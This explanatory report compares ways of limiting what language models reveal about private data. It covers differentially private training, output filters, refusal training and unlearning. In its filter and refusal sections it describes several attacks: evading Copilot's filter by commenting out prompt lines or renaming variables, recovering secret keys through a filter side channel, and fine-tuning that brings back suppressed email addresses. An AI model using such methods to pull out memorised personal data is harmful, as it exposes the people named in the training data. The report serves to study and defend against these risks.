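VaultGemma is a 1-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. According to the technical report *VaultGemma* (2025), its developers trained it on the same 13-trillion-token collection as an earlier model, Gemma 2 27B. The privacy guarantee for each sequence has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each copy of a repeated sequence counts separately, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. If a sequence appears seven times, its presence could change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, apart from the small allowance δ.

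Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and compared its output with the next 50. VaultGemma reproduced none of the continuations, even when up to 10 per cent of the tokens could differ. Every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some.

Most of those samples probably appeared only once. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, ran a harder test with 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection:

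| Model | Exact copies | Up to 10% different |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 10.9% | 17.1% |

Private training reduced exact copying by only about 30 per cent on these passages. This does not break the guarantee, which allows a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for a passage that appears five times. The test is also limited because Google has not published the training data. Outsiders cannot confirm that VaultGemma trained on these passages, and Diwan and colleagues did not compare them with passages that were certainly not in the data.

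They also sent VaultGemma 200 prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two answers matched real people, which the researchers acknowledge is not firm evidence of memorisation.

### What the guarantee costs

VaultGemma's training took 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each, or some 53 trillion tokens in total. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, this required about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, 22 times as many as for GPT-J, which has six times as many parameters. At the prices used earlier for GPT-J, this would cost about $660,000.

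The model is still much weaker than an ordinary one of its size. It correctly answered 11 per cent of the questions in TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, while Gemma 3 1B answered 40 per cent and GPT-2, from 2019, answered 6 per cent. Sinha and McKenna say it is about as useful as ordinary models from around five years earlier.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) gave language models the titles of Wikipedia articles, had them write the articles, and used a program to check each claim against the original. On science topics, the original supported 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4 per cent of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 scored 39.1 per cent, although these articles were written after it was trained.

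Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more possible tokens. A private model therefore often gives a wrong answer when one might hope for no answer.

Differential privacy makes rare facts hard to learn for the same reason that it protects rare phone numbers. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all, and with an ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of them. These thresholds come from a small experiment and do not carry over to VaultGemma, which learned some facts with an ε of 2 because of its much larger batches and training set. But the guarantee is meant to keep out any fact that only one web page mentions, whether it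 is Marit's number or the first symptoms of a rare disease.

By late 2026 nobody seems to have published a larger language model trained privately from scratch. In a June conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used VaultGemma as the example of private training at scale, but focused on fine-tuning. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applied private fine-tuning to a code-completion model.

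Private fine-tuning protects only the data used in fine-tuning. *VaultGemma* warns that anything the model memorised earlier stays in it. Private fine-tuning would still suit a clinic that fine-tunes a model on patients' letters, because the clinic knows whose letters they are and fine-tuned models can memorise details that appear only once. But the clinic might gain less from the fine-tuning. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on articles about AI, its share of supported claims rose from 32.9 to 37.7 per cent without differential privacy, but only to 33.8 per cent with it, at an ε of 16.

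Changing the training objective has reduced copying in much larger models, though without a formal guarantee. *Apertus* reports that its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models reproduced passages from old books, planted up to 128 times in the training data, no more closely than passages they had never trained on. This is a better result than VaultGemma's on repeated text, but the tests differ, and results for long book passages do not show that a short phone number is safe.

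### How output filters work

An output filter checks a chatbot's answer before the user sees it. Some filters look for text that matches the training data, while others look for personal data from any source.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter of the first kind in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). Before the model adds a token, the program checks whether that token and the nine before it match a sequence in the training data. If so, it rules out that token and the model picks another. To make this fast, the program stores the sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally flags one it does not contain. For 800 gigabytes of text, the table took up 1.6 gigabytes, because it left out sequences that were not repeated.

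The filter made the output much less similar to the training text, for models of every size tested, without reducing their performance on other tasks. It would prevent a chatbot from accidentally reciting a whole page, but a phone number is harder to protect. The filter might force the model to change one digit of Marit's number, but the sequence would then no longer match the training text, so the model could output the remaining digits correctly. A stranger who knew this would have only 81 numbers to try, since any one of the nine digits after the 07 could be wrong, and each has nine possible replacements.

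Filters of the second kind detect names, addresses and numbers. OpenAI released one, Privacy Filter, on 22 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*, 2026). This small open-weight language model labels eight types of private information, including names, phone numbers and passwords. It uses context to distinguish a private person's details from information meant to be public. Developers can use it to clean training data, and it could also check a chatbot's answers.

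On a standard test, OpenAI found that the filter caught 98 per cent of the personal details, and that 94 per cent of what it flagged was correct. Results may be much worse on unfamiliar text. In one specialised field, the filter's combined score for these two measures was 54 per cent, rising to 96 per cent after OpenAI fine-tuned it on examples from that field. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and does not make data anonymous.

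### Why near-copies get through

GitHub's programming assistant Copilot has an optional filter that blocks suggestions if about 150 characters match public code. An 11-digit phone number is too short to trigger it. Ippolito and colleagues also got whole blocks of memorised code past the filter by putting a comment symbol before each line of the prompt or translating the variable names into French. Copilot continued in the same style, so its output no longer matched the public code. In some cases its output passed the filter without either change to the prompt, because the capital letters or spaces differed from the original.

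More recent work measures how much an exact filter would miss. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, estimate the total probability of the continuations that differ from the original by only a few tokens. There are too many to check one by one, because changing up to two tokens in a 50-token passage already gives more than a trillion versions. Their method therefore follows only the most probable continuations, which gives a minimum for the total.

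A filter that blocks only exact copies of a whole passage would let near-copies through. A Llama model produced one passage from *The Great Gatsby* word for word with a probability of 14.3 per cent, and two nearly identical versions with a combined probability of 21.5 per cent. In a test on Wikipedia text with OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, 1.42 per cent of passages could be extracted word for word, and 2.57 per cent when small differences were allowed. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) also counts near-copies, because long reproductions are rarely exact.

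A near-copy of a phone number is usually useless, unless the attacker can try the alternatives or the digits are spelled out as words. But a reworded story can do as much harm as the original. For example, a village pharmacist's neighbours would recognise an account of her bankruptcy and divorce however it was worded.

### What a filter gives away

A filter that blocks training text can also reveal what that text was. An attacker can guess a sequence and repeat it in the prompt so many times that almost any model would continue the pattern. If the chatbot doesn't continue it, the filter has probably blocked the sequence because it is in the training data.

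*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* used this method to recover secret keys that protect computer logins. The researchers added 1,000 keys to a filter for GPT-Neo and guessed them one token at a time, starting from the standard first line of a key file. They recovered about 90 per cent, with around 340,000 queries on average. They had not trained the model on these keys, so all the information came from the filter. Differential privacy would not have helped, because its guarantee covers the model and not a separate list of the training data.

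Marit's number could be easier to recover. An attacker who knew the text before it would need at most 90 guesses, ten for each of the nine digits after the 07. A filter that blocks every phone number, whether or not it was in the training data, avoids this problem but also blocks helpline numbers.

### Refusal training and downloaded models

Developers can also train a model to decline requests for private details. This helps when someone asks directly, but the 2023 attack on ChatGPT showed that memorised text can remain in a model after such training.

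An output filter is a separate program, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter. Even for a hosted model, a filter may not satisfy the EDPB's test for anonymity. Refusal training changes the model's parameters, so it comes with the download, but further training can weaken it.

This can happen by accident. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied models that refused fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data. A simple test of the numbers inside the models still identified at least 97 per cent of harmful requests when applied at the end of the request, but typically missed 39 per cent when applied just before the reply began. The models had kept the information that a request was harmful, but it had less effect on the answer. The study did not specifically test requests for personal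 data.

Fine-tuning can also bring back personal data that a model no longer gives out. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on names and email addresses from Enron, then on ordinary text until the models recalled fewer of the addresses. They then had each model guess addresses for a list of names and fine-tuned it on the guesses to which it gave the highest probability. This attack needed no real addresses. The share of original addresses recovered rose by 6 to 21 percentage points.

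In one comparison, the same fine-tuning raised address recovery from 42 to 63 per cent in a model that had learned the addresses, but did not raise it in a matching model that had not. Better guessing alone therefore cannot explain the increase. The attack worked much less well on random details, which is reassuring for phone numbers. It was also much less effective after unlearning with NPO, so unlearning may protect a downloaded model better than hiding the data, although rounding the parameters can partly reverse the unlearning.

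### The remedies compared

Only remedies that change what a model learns can protect it after release, and they must be applied before release because later fixes do not reach copies people already have.

| Remedy | Stage | Main cost | Strength of guarantee | Survives release of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting less | Before training | Lost knowledge, especially in specialised fields | Complete for details that appear nowhere else in the data | Yes |
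| Filtering personal data | Before training | Some computing and lost detail | None; filters miss unusual formats and context | Yes |
| Deduplication | Before training | Low | None, but about ten times less copying in tests | Yes |
| Training objective that discourages copying | During training | Appears modest | None, but good results on long passages | Yes, as far as tests show |
| Differential privacy | During training | High, in both computing and accuracy | Mathematical, but weak for details in many protected units | Yes |
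| Retraining without the data | After training | A full training run | Exact for the removed text, but not for copies elsewhere | Yes, in the new version |
| Approximate unlearning | After training | Low to moderate | Usually none | Partly; rounding or fine-tuning can undo it |
| Refusal training | After training | Low | None | Weakly; fine-tuning can remove it |
| Output filter | In use | Low, plus some wrongly blocked answers | None against paraphrases, and it may reveal training data | No |
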